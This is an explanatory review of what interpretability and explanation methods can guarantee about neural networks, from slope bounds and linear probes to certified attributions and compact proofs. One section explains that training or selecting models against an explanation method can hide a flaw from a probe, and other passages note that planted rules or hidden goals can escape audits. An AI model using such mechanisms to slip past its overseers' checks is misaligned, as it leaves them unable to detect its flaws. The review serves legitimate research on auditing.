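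These measurements suggest that ordinary image classifiers are much less steep than the proofs allow. But the steepest slope measured in one small network grew 63-fold during training, so training doesn't always make networks smoother. Measurements can also miss a steep place that no sample comes near, such as the edge of a planted rule.

Language models pose a harder problem, because even a loose upper bound on their Lipschitz constant may not exist. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Like $x^2$, whose slope grows without limit as $x$ grows, it has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on such bounds, reports no transformer with certified robustness comparable to that of convolutional networks, an older design for images.

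Changing a network's architecture can guarantee that a bound exists, but the bound may be too large to be useful. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer with 145 million parameters built this way. When it matched an ordinary model's accuracy at predicting the next token, 39.4%, its proven bound was $10^{264}$. If such a model's output is 1 above some cutoff, the bound guarantees that the output stays above the cutoff only for input changes smaller than $10^{-264}$. Numbers in a network typically have about seven significant digits or fewer, so the network cannot represent a change that small in a value near 1.

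On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the same network's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. As with ResNet50, the measurements are reassuring, but the proven bound gives no practical guarantee.

*BlockCert* (2025) certifies slope bounds for selected parts of TinyLlama, a small language model. It only assumes a bound for whole blocks of the network, because nobody can yet prove one for real transformers over all inputs.

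Even a tight slope bound would not by itself make gradients informative, since the theorem of Günther and colleagues also requires a limit on curvature. Also, a change to text that seems small to a person may not be small for the network. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) finds that language models separate the internal representations of prompts with the same meaning, and that forcing the difference between two such prompts to zero at one layer makes the outputs more alike. A model with a modest slope could therefore still answer two paraphrases differently.

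### Are concepts directions?

The theorem that any algorithm can match any network applies to every network that meets its conditions, smooth or not. Avoiding its conclusion requires restricting the alignment map, usually to linear functions. The justification for using linear functions is the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space.

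Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, takes two more specific claims from Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. The first is that a network represents a combination of concepts by adding their vectors. The second is that a longer vector represents a more intense concept, or greater confidence that the concept is present. There is good evidence for some version of the hypothesis. Linear probes work well, as Hewitt accepts, and so does steering, in which researchers add a vector to the activations to change a model's behaviour. But Sutter and colleagues note that, because networks compute non-linear functions, there is no reason in principle for them to store information linearly.

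One known exception is mild. In 2025, Engels and co-authors found that language models represent days of the week as a ring. If the days are evenly spaced, day $k$ lies at

$$\big(\cos(2\pi k/7),\; \sin(2\pi k/7)\big).$$

With Monday at $k = 0$, Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so a method that uses only that direction cannot distinguish them. A linear method still works if researchers allow the variable two dimensions, because the seven points are the corners of a heptagon and a straight line can separate any corner from the other six.

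Other exceptions are more serious. In 2024, Csordás and co-authors trained recurrent networks, an older design, to repeat sequences. The networks marked each position in the sequence by the size of a vector. The hypothesis predicts a separate direction for each position instead, and without separate directions, no rotation can put the positions into separate coordinates.

Hewitt used gradient descent to look for steering vectors that would be counterexamples in ordinary language models. One vector steered a model towards four different tasks depending on the vector's length, including writing responses with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. These results contradict the claims about lengthening and adding vectors, respectively.

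Someone could object that an optimiser found these vectors and the network would never produce them itself. Hewitt replies that vectors obtained by averaging activations are no more natural and steer less well. This is a good reply for controlling a model by steering, since steering also pushes activations to unusual values. It is less relevant to how a network stores information on ordinary inputs.

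It matters whether the linear representation hypothesis holds for some concepts or for all of them. Many uses of a linear probe require only that one particular concept is represented linearly, which researchers can test. But ruling out every hidden goal with linear tools requires that no goal is stored in any other way. Successful probes can't establish this, because they don't reveal the concepts that linear methods miss. Even if every concept were linear, the 2026 theorem on spurious variables would still apply.

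### Single neurons and learned features

Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. For example, a well-known neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If each neuron instead represented one concept, researchers would not have to choose an alignment map.

Sparse autoencoders, which were meant to supply better units, find units that depend partly on the random seed used in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the seed. In one large autoencoder, only about 30% of the features also appeared under other seeds. The features are therefore not identifiable from the network and the training objective, whereas two researchers who study the same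 weights study the same neurons. The usual summary scores don't settle which features are real, since they often fail to distinguish what a network has learned from artefacts that also appear in networks with random weights.

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing.

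The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested descriptions of neurons in a larger Qwen model. An AI judge used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. The study also found that most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the rest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

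Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible conclusion at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. But the same neuron can serve unrelated contexts at different times. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the Gospel writer. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John".

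These results come from several groups using different methods and considerably weaken the case against neurons, but they fall well short of guaranteeing that someone has understood a model. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied to Cammarata that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Model size is one obstacle to understanding. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

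"Nearly unchanged" also describes an average. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. If the loss was 2 before, it rose by 0.058. That rise could be spread evenly over all tokens, or it could come entirely from one token in 100, with the model giving the correct token about 330 times less probability in each of those cases. An auditor looking for rare behaviour would need to know how the rise was distributed.

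Tigges and colleagues document a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role involving tornadoes. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) observes that researchers originally wanted interpretability to anticipate new behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron's description is least reliable in those situations, because it summarises what the neuron did on a sample of text.

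Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, the neurons wouldn't determine a network's algorithm. A natural basis removes the freedom to choose an alignment map, but several algorithms may still fit. In Méloux and colleagues' XOR network, all 45,543 interpretations of the circuits assigned logic gates to the original neurons, without rotating or mixing them.

### Selection against an explanation method

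Evidence about typical networks applies to a new network only if the new one resembles them. It may not resemble them if it was trained or selected based on its explanations.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, 100 of which share a flaw, and a probe that catches 90 of the flawed ones and never flags a sound one. After the developer discards every flagged model, 910 remain and only ten of them are flawed, so the selection has helped. If the developer runs the same probe on the remaining models, it flags none of them. Its sensitivity has dropped from 90% on the original candidates to zero on the remaining ones, although neither the probe nor any of the models has changed.

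Training can have a similar effect without anyone discarding a model. If training rewards explanations that look harmless, it can remove the flaw or just change how the flaw appears in the explanation. Günther and colleagues cite work showing that people can develop a model and its explanations together so that the explanations always look harmless. After such training, harmless-looking explanations are much weaker evidence that the model lacks the flaw than they were before.

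This does not affect a proven bound on a network's slope, because the bound concerns the weights and holds however the network acquired them. A success rate measured on other models has to be measured again on models that went through the same training and selection, with an independent way to tell which of them have the flaw.

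## What can be guaranteed about an explanation of a single output, and at what cost?

Researchers can prove several useful things about how a particular model arrives at a single output. These guarantees do not contradict the impossibility theorems, because each uses something an ordinary attribution lacks, such as a known limit on the model's slope or thousands of extra model runs.

### Running the model many times

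You can test whether a model responds to a feature by changing the feature and rerunning the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs it takes to be confident of the answer. For a given input and $p$ features, the inputs you can reach by raising each feature by up to $\delta$ form a box. The test has to distinguish models whose output doesn't rise anywhere in the box from models whose output rises by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in it. It assumes that the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, where the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one feature.

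The test runs the model at $n$ random points in the box and flags it if the output rises at any of them. (The paper's main text flags only rises above $\varepsilon$, which would miss a model whose output rises by exactly $\varepsilon$. The appendix has the correct version.) The test never flags a model whose output doesn't rise, so its specificity is 1. According to the theorem, its sensitivity is

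$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{p}\right)^{n}.$$

If the output rises by $\varepsilon$ at some point, the slope limit keeps it above its original value at every point less than $\varepsilon/L$ away. Those points form a cube with sides of $2\varepsilon/L$, which fills a share $(2\varepsilon/L\delta)^p$ of the box.

In the paper's example, ten pixels contain a watermark, $L$ is 1, each pixel can change by 0.05, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output. The cube then fills $0.4^{10}$ of the box, or about one part in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues say that roughly 20,000 runs give a sensitivity of over 90%, but by their formula, reaching 90% takes about 22,000.

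The formula underestimates the number of runs needed when the output peaks near the edge of the box, because the proof assumes that the whole cube lies inside the box. If the peak is at a corner, only 1/1,024 of the cube is inside, and the test needs about 22 million runs. A regular grid with three evenly spaced values per feature avoids this problem. Every point in the box is less than $\varepsilon/L$ from a grid point, so $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ runs are certain to detect the rise, wherever it is.

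The grid needs 3.5 billion runs for twenty features. A second theorem in the paper shows that no choice of points avoids this exponential growth, even if every run also returns the gradient. In the example, any test with a sensitivity and specificity of 95% needs at least 922 runs, and each additional feature doubles that minimum. But three runs are enough for a single feature. A loan applicant who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help could get a guaranteed answer with fewer runs than her SHAP values would take.

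The guarantee depends on knowing $L$, the limit on the model's slope. If the model could be ten times as steep, the ten-feature grid would need about $10^{14}$ runs. The planted rule about savings ending in 4417 makes the loan decision jump, so no finite $L$ exists and the test can miss the rule. The size of the network affects only how much computation each run takes, so the method can be used on any model whose slope someone can bound. Bilodeau and colleagues used a similar procedure to find the right answers in their experiments, running small networks at 20 values of each feature, but without a proven limit on the slope. They also point out that such a limit is not generally enough to make SHAP or Integrated Gradients reliable, so the improvement comes from the extra runs.

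### Revealing more of the input

An explanation can also be a set of features, such as the quarter of an image with the highest SHAP values. To test it, researchers blank out everything else and check whether the classifier gives the same answer. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example in which a Vision Transformer classifier still recognised a goldfish from such a selection, but changed its answer to an axolotl when shown one more patch of the image.

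An explanation that selects some of an input's features is stable if revealing more of them to the model never changes the prediction. For an image of 64 patches with 16 selected, checking this directly would take $2^{48}$ model runs, or about 280 trillion, because every combination of the other 48 patches must be tested. A weaker guarantee can be certified instead, which is that the prediction stays the same when any $r$ or fewer patches are added.

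To do so, they change the classifier. The new one runs the original on many copies of the image, in which each patch survives with probability $\lambda$, and averages the results. Revealing one more patch matters only in the copies that keep it, which are a share $\lambda$ of the total, so it changes the average probability of any class by at most $\lambda$. In the worst case, the leading class loses $\lambda$ and the runner-up gains $\lambda$. If their probabilities are $p_A$ and $p_B$, the prediction is safe for up to

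$$r = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda}$$

additional patches. With $\lambda = 1/8$ and probabilities of 0.75 and 0.15, $r$ is 2.4, so any two patches are safe.

Since the lead can't exceed 1, a guarantee for even one patch requires $\lambda \le 1/2$. Smaller values give stronger guarantees but leave the original classifier with only a small part of each image. Accuracy fell as $\lambda$ decreased, particularly for ResNet50. The guarantee also applies only to the new classifier, so it doesn't cover a system that already uses the original.

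The extra computation is modest, because suitably correlated masks give the exact average in 64 runs. Xue and colleagues applied the method to ResNet50 and a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and to RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on tweets. The certified numbers were quite conservative. When the researchers searched for patches that would change the prediction, it often stayed the same even after they had changed as much as half of the image.

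SHAP only proposes the patches here. The guarantee would be just as strong for randomly chosen patches if the classifier's lead were the same, so it doesn't show that SHAP ranked the features correctly.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid changing the classifier by asking how often the prediction survives. Their stability rate is the share of all combinations of up to $r$ additional features that leave the prediction unchanged. They estimate it by trying $N$ random combinations. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate, with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, if

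$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this means 150 runs, regardless of the size of the network or the image. In tests on the same kinds of model, features chosen by LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates on images than those chosen by gradient-based methods, and every method did better than random selection. On RoBERTa, the methods were harder to tell apart.

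The paper also describes a way to certify the original, strict kind of stability by sampling, but the theorem only limits how common exceptions are likely to be and does not rule them out. If 22 random combinations in a row leave the prediction unchanged, one can be 90% confident that at most 10% of all combinations would change it.

Random sampling can easily miss rare exceptions. Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches and select 49, which leaves 147 hidden. Suppose the prediction changes whenever two particular hidden patches are revealed together. Among all the ways to reveal up to three hidden patches, about one in 3,600 includes both, so 150 random trials would miss the change 96% of the time. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are statistical rather than adversarial and may be insufficient when the stakes are high.

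### Proving that some features are enough

A sufficient reason is a stronger claim than stability because it guarantees the output whatever values the other features take, not only when they are blank. Sampling can't establish that a set of features is sufficient. Marques-Silva (2023) reports in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* that the vast majority of feature sets returned by methods that treat the model as a black box, such as Anchors, are not sufficient.

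A deletion algorithm can find a set of features that guarantees the output and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. It starts with every feature fixed at its actual value and tries letting them vary one at a time. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has either a high income or both savings and a guarantor, and an approved applicant has all three.

| Feature to release | Features free to vary | Can the decision change? | Result |
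|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Income | No | Release it |
| Savings | Income, savings | Yes | Keep it fixed |
| Guarantor | Income, guarantor | Yes | Keep it fixed |

The explanation consists of savings and a guarantor. One pass through the features is enough because, as Marques-Silva explains, fixing more features can never break the guarantee. If freeing savings can change the decision when only income is already free, it can also do so when more features are free. The algorithm therefore checks each feature once instead of examining every subset.

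The result depends on the order. If the algorithm starts with savings and the guarantor, it releases both and keeps only income. Both explanations are minimal, but only the one with income alone is the smallest possible.

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) applied this algorithm to neural networks in *VeriX*. They passed each question to a verifier, a program that either proves that no permitted change alters the prediction or finds a change that does. Each feature that stays fixed therefore comes with a counterfactual, without extra computation. For an image of a handwritten 2, the explanation included some of the black background as well as the strokes, because white pixels in certain places could turn the 2 into a 0 or a 3. Wu and colleagues also tested the method on a network for taxiing aircraft.

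Each released feature can vary by at most a chosen amount $\epsilon$, and larger changes can still alter the prediction. If $\epsilon$ is so small that no permitted change alters the prediction, the algorithm releases every feature and the explanation is empty.

The main obstacle is time, because the verifier has to answer a question for every feature, and each answer can be slow. Asking all the questions at once would give wrong results. In the example, the algorithm could release either income or savings alone, but not both. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, get around this with an upper bound on how far the score of a wrong class could rise above the score of the right one. Let $b$ be the value of this bound at the actual input, and let $c_j$ be the most that feature $j$ could add to it. Releasing a whole set of features $A$ is safe if, for every wrong class,

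$$b + \sum_{j \in A} c_j \le 0.$$

For example, if a wrong class trails by 3 points, the algorithm can release three features together when they could add at most 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7 points, a total of 2.8. The bounds overestimate the true effects, so the explanation may contain features it doesn't need, but it is always sufficient. *FAME* also measures how much larger its explanations are than truly minimal ones.

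With this method, Boumazouza and colleagues produced the first such explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. Exact methods are intractable for this network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) instead finds explanations for a smaller stand-in network, built so that whatever is sufficient for the stand-in is also sufficient for the original. It then gradually adds detail to the stand-in to shrink the explanation. These are impressive advances for formal methods, but the networks are tiny compared with current language models.

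With continuous features, a sufficient reason may fix income at an exact figure, which a random applicant almost never shares. By the standard of Günther and colleagues, such an explanation can be uninformative on trees of unlimited depth, for much the same reason as SHAP. Giving the fixed features a range instead of an exact value remedies this. If a verifier proves that everyone with an income between 48,000 and 55,000 dollars and savings above 20,000 gets the same decision, it has established an anchor with a precision of 1.

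Similar bounds can certify a finding about a network's internals. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) considers attention heads, the components of a transformer that give a weight to each token. Suppose that, for all permitted changes to the input, token A gets a weight between 0.40 and 0.70, token B between 0.10 and 0.45, and token C at most 0.08. The ranges of A and B overlap, but the weights must add up to 1, so A always gets at least $1 - 0.45 - 0.08 = 0.47$ and keeps the largest weight. The proof does not cover what the rest of the network does with the head's output.

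### Building a simpler model

All these guarantees are easier to obtain for simple or smooth models. A lower slope limit reduces the number of runs a test needs, and a verifier can usually compute tighter bounds. A developer who can still choose the model can therefore train one from the restricted classes for which Günther and colleagues proved that explanations are informative, and tell the explanations' recipients what the restriction is.

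Marques-Silva argues that even a decision tree needs explaining, contrary to common belief, because the path to a decision can include irrelevant conditions. The bank, for example, approves anyone with a high income, or with both savings and a guarantor. A tree for this policy might test savings first, then the guarantor, then income. An applicant with savings, no guarantor and a high income is approved only after all three tests, although her income alone was enough. The deletion algorithm finds the shorter reason, and each of its checks is quick for a tree.

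For a loan decision based on a few dozen features, a shallow decision tree may be accurate enough. Neural networks are harder to simplify. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that special training can reduce a network's sensitivity to small changes but not eliminate it. They cite ImageNet work in which even networks trained to be robust had provably safe regions spanning only a few pixels. The prospects are currently worse for language models. The transformer that Newhouse and colleagues built to have a guaranteed slope limit matched an ordinary model's accuracy only when that limit was far too large to be useful. Training a simpler model also doesn't help an auditor who has to assess an existing one.

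### Problems that are hard to compute

Some of the costs are unavoidable, at least in the worst case. The sum property gives a short proof that exact SHAP values are hard to compute. Take any logical formula with $d$ yes-or-no variables, and a model that outputs 1 if the variables satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network not much larger than the formula can do this. If the baseline makes all $2^d$ inputs equally likely, then

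$$\sum_j \phi_j(x) = f(x) - \frac{\text{number of satisfying inputs}}{2^d}.$$

Anyone who could compute the SHAP values at one input could therefore count the inputs that satisfy the formula. This counting problem is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

This matters less in practice, because approximate SHAP values are much easier to compute. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, averaging a feature's effect over about 74,000 random orderings and baseline inputs gives its SHAP value to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. The failures of SHAP described earlier affect the exact values too, so more computing power would not have prevented them.

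Sufficient reasons are hard to compute for two reasons. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* notes that the questions put to a verifier are NP-complete. Finding the smallest sufficient reason can also be hard, even when each check is easy. Suppose a bank has several lists of criteria and approves only applicants who meet at least one criterion on every list. For an applicant who meets all the criteria, a set of them is sufficient for approval exactly when it includes at least one from each list. Finding the smallest such set is the hitting set problem, which Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. The deletion algorithm quickly finds a minimal set here, but not necessarily the smallest. Wu and colleagues think finding the smallest is often too difficult for large models, so they choose a deletion order that tends to give small explanations.

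These results mean that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, and whether P = NP is still an open question. None of them relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger claim that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Arguments that used the hypothesis to show that a verifier's worst-case running time must grow exponentially with the size of the network no longer hold. Verification can still be impractical for a network with millions of units, even if its running time grows more slowly than an exponential.

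The lower bound of Bilodeau and colleagues is unaffected for a different reason. It is the minimum number of times someone must run the model, so processing the outputs faster wouldn't lower it.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, also count queries. They consider an outside auditor, or a group of users, who suspect that a company invents its explanations and who collect decisions with their explanations to check whether these are consistent. They show that this can take an excessive number of queries, especially when there are many features. The number depends heavily on how local the explanations are, meaning how small a region each one describes.

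Suppose the auditors see only random applicants, with ten independent features spread evenly over their ranges. If an explanation covers a tenth of the range of each feature, another applicant has a $10^{-10}$ chance of falling within its region. Even with a million other applicants, the chance that any of them does is about one in 10,000, so the auditors would almost certainly have nothing to compare the explanation with. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that, for complex models with many features, giving each person a prediction and an explanation may not be enough, because users cannot check that the explanations aren't made up. An auditor with access to the model's weights can at least recompute the explanations.

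## Can an account of a network's mechanism be turned into a proof about its behaviour?

A guarantee about a single output covers at most a small region of inputs. Running the network on every input can prove something about all of them, but only if there are few enough. Researchers who understand how the network works may be able to prove nearly as much with far less computation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judged mechanistic accounts by whether they yield a short proof of a strong bound on the network's performance.

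Suppose the bound concerns accuracy. The researchers write a program $C$ that reads a network's weights and returns a number, and they prove once that, for every network $M$ with the same architecture,

$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M).$$

Running $C$ on one network then gives a proven lower bound on its accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation this takes. $C$ could try every input and return the exact accuracy, or it could immediately return 0, which is a valid bound but a useless one. An account of the mechanism helps researchers find a $C$ that takes less computation than trying every input and gives a better bound than 0.

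This avoids the problem that many incompatible accounts can fit one network. The inequality holds even for networks that don't work the way the researchers think, so a mistaken account can weaken the bound but can't make it false. If two incompatible accounts both give short proofs, both bounds are true. But the proof supports only the bound. It doesn't show which account is right, so it gives no reason to expect the same accuracy on new kinds of input.

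### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer, one attention head and 8,320 parameters. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The model attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number one below it, and it copies what it attends to. In the sequence 49, 50, 49, 49, the 50 still gets about 53% of the attention.

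The brute-force proof runs the model on all $64^4$ sequences, or about 16.8 million. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Fix the largest number $m$, the last number $q$ and one wrong answer. The right answer beats the wrong one exactly when a certain sum, with one term for each number in the sequence, is positive. If the other two numbers are $s$ and $t$, then

$$c_m + c_q + c_s + c_t = \tfrac12\big[(c_m + c_q + 2c_s) + (c_m + c_q + 2c_t)\big].$$

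Each bracket on the right belongs to a sequence with at most three different numbers. If the model gets both sequences right, both brackets are positive, and it gets the original right too. (The order of the numbers has a small effect, and the proof assumes the worst case.) The number of cases therefore grows with $64^3$ instead of $64^4$. Storing intermediate results reduces the computation much further, and the whole proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force.

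To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues had to avoid going through all combinations of three numbers, so they bounded parts of the model separately and added up the worst cases. This can give a bound far below the true minimum. Suppose one part contributes $y$ to the right answer's lead and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but the separate worst cases are 0 and −10, so the bound is −10. If one knows that the second part depends mainly on $y$, one can move its average for each $y$ into the first part before taking the worst cases, and the bound becomes 0. This trick doubled the accuracy that one of their proofs guaranteed.

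| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Parts bounded separately, with the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Parts bounded separately, without it | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Simplified attention and direct path, with standard error bounds | $2^{22}$ | 0.0003% |

Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds on the network's behaviour. Among some proofs of equal length, the bound was tighter for networks that the account of the mechanism described more accurately. This supports using the tightness of a bound to judge how accurate an account is.

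The last row of the table shows the main obstacle, which is that a simplification can be nearly exact and still ruin the proof. In these models, one pattern (attend more to larger numbers) accounts for almost all of the attention scores and is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. But the scores come from multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. A thousand errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 32, but a proof that doesn't track the signs has to allow for 1,000. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers.

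Even the 95.3% bound allows about 790,000 wrong answers, although the models make about 13,000. If someone had planted an exception in one of these models, it could be among the sequences the proof doesn't cover.

### Arithmetic and group operations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs for evaluating any causal account of a network, however researchers found it. The method has helped researchers judge between rival accounts. In 2024, Wilson Wu, Jaburi and co-authors studied networks trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects, an example of a group operation. Earlier explanations of such networks differed, and none yielded a useful bound. The new explanation gave a proof that was about three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The saving is modest, but there are only 14,400 pairs of rearrangements to check.

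Yip and co-authors, also in 2024, studied transformers that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. These transformers contain a ReLU layer, which the models of Gross and colleagues lacked. Yip and co-authors found that the layer approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the layer's behaviour without working through every input to it.

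### Circuits with certificates

A compact proof bounds how well a network performs. One can also try to prove that a circuit, a small part of the network, behaves like the whole network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) did this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* using a verifier, a program that can also certify explanations of single outputs.

Their certificates cover two kinds of agreement. For input robustness, the rest of the network is held at fixed values, often zero, and the circuit's output must stay within $\delta$ of the full network's for every input in a region:

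$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } z \in \mathcal{Z}.$$

For patching robustness, the input stays fixed and the rest of the network can take any values it would take on inputs from a region. The circuit's output must again stay within $\delta$ of the original. This addresses the complaint that setting components to zero is arbitrary.

A verifier normally checks one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input. For patching robustness, the full network receives a second input and passes the values of its non-circuit components to the copy. The verifier then tries to prove that the difference between the two relevant outputs never exceeds $\delta$. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping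 each removal only if the verifier can still prove the bound.

Hadad and colleagues compared this with the usual method, which checks agreement only on sample images. They then tested whether the circuits from the usual method were robust across the whole region.

| Network | Components | Size from samples | Share robust | Certified size | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
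| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits are only slightly larger, but they take more computing time to find, and each guarantee covers only a tiny region of inputs. For the digits, each pixel could change by at most 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of 0.05, the certified circuits contained 28.8 of the 31 neurons on average, so they no longer simplified the network much. The patching-robust circuits for photographs kept 65.6 of the 72 filters.

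The certificate for the three image classifiers also covers only the score of the correct class. Another class could score higher in the circuit without violating the bound, so the circuit and the network can give different answers. Hadad and colleagues also tried other measures, including one that requires the winning class to stay the same.

### Finding the smallest circuit

Small circuits are easier to understand, but a circuit that cannot lose any single component may still be far from the smallest. Suppose a network computes $v_1 - v_2 + v_3$ for inputs $x$ between 0 and 1, and all three components equal $x$, so the output is $x$. Setting any one component to zero changes the output, so a search that removes components one at a time keeps all three, even though $v_3$ alone gives the right output.

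The search goes wrong because adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. In the example, $v_3$ is faithful on its own, but $v_3$ and $v_1$ together give $2x$. Hadad and colleagues prove that if additions never make a faithful circuit unfaithful, one pass through the components finds a circuit that contains no smaller faithful circuit. To guarantee this property, they require both kinds of robustness and a condition on the activations, namely that two groups of components can take together any values they can take separately. This strong condition fails in the example because $v_1$ and $v_2$ are always equal, and neurons that read the same input will usually constrain one another's values.

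Even then, the result need not be the smallest circuit overall. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of the search, and several kinds of approximation, are intractable for ordinary feedforward networks (*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, preprint 2024, conference paper 2025).

A simple construction shows why approximation may not help. Take a network with one component that is always needed and 1,000 others, each of which adds 1 to the output whenever the input satisfies a logical formula. If no input satisfies the formula, the smallest faithful circuit has one component. If some input does, it has 1,001. A polynomial-time algorithm that always came within a factor of 100 of the smallest size would therefore determine whether the formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem. The argument assumes only that P ≠ NP, so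 OpenAI's refutation of the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 doesn't affect it.

These are worst cases, and a particular network may be much easier. A weaker requirement can also make the search easier. Adolfi and co-authors' "quasi-minimal" circuit needs only one component whose removal would break it. Binary search over a fixed ordering of the components can find such a circuit by locating a point where removing one more component breaks it. With 72 filters, this takes about seven checks. One pass that tries each filter takes 72, and repeated passes until no more can be removed may take 2,628. But each check can itself be hard, since it means determining whether two networks agree on infinitely many inputs. Checking a finite sample is easy, so most researchers do that, but it gives no guarantee.

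Hadad and colleagues also found a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit. If removing a set of components always breaks the network, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of that set. The size of the smallest collection that includes a member of every such set is therefore a lower limit on circuit size. For the 31 neurons of the digit classifier, they considered the 4,991 sets of up to three neurons. In some runs, the size of the circuit from the one-pass search matched the lower limit, which proves that the circuit was as small as possible.

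### Estimates that new arguments can revise

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, funded the work of Gross and colleagues and has pursued a different way to handle the accumulation of errors. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu propose making heuristic estimates by assuming that unexplained quantities are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, rather than assuming the worst about them.

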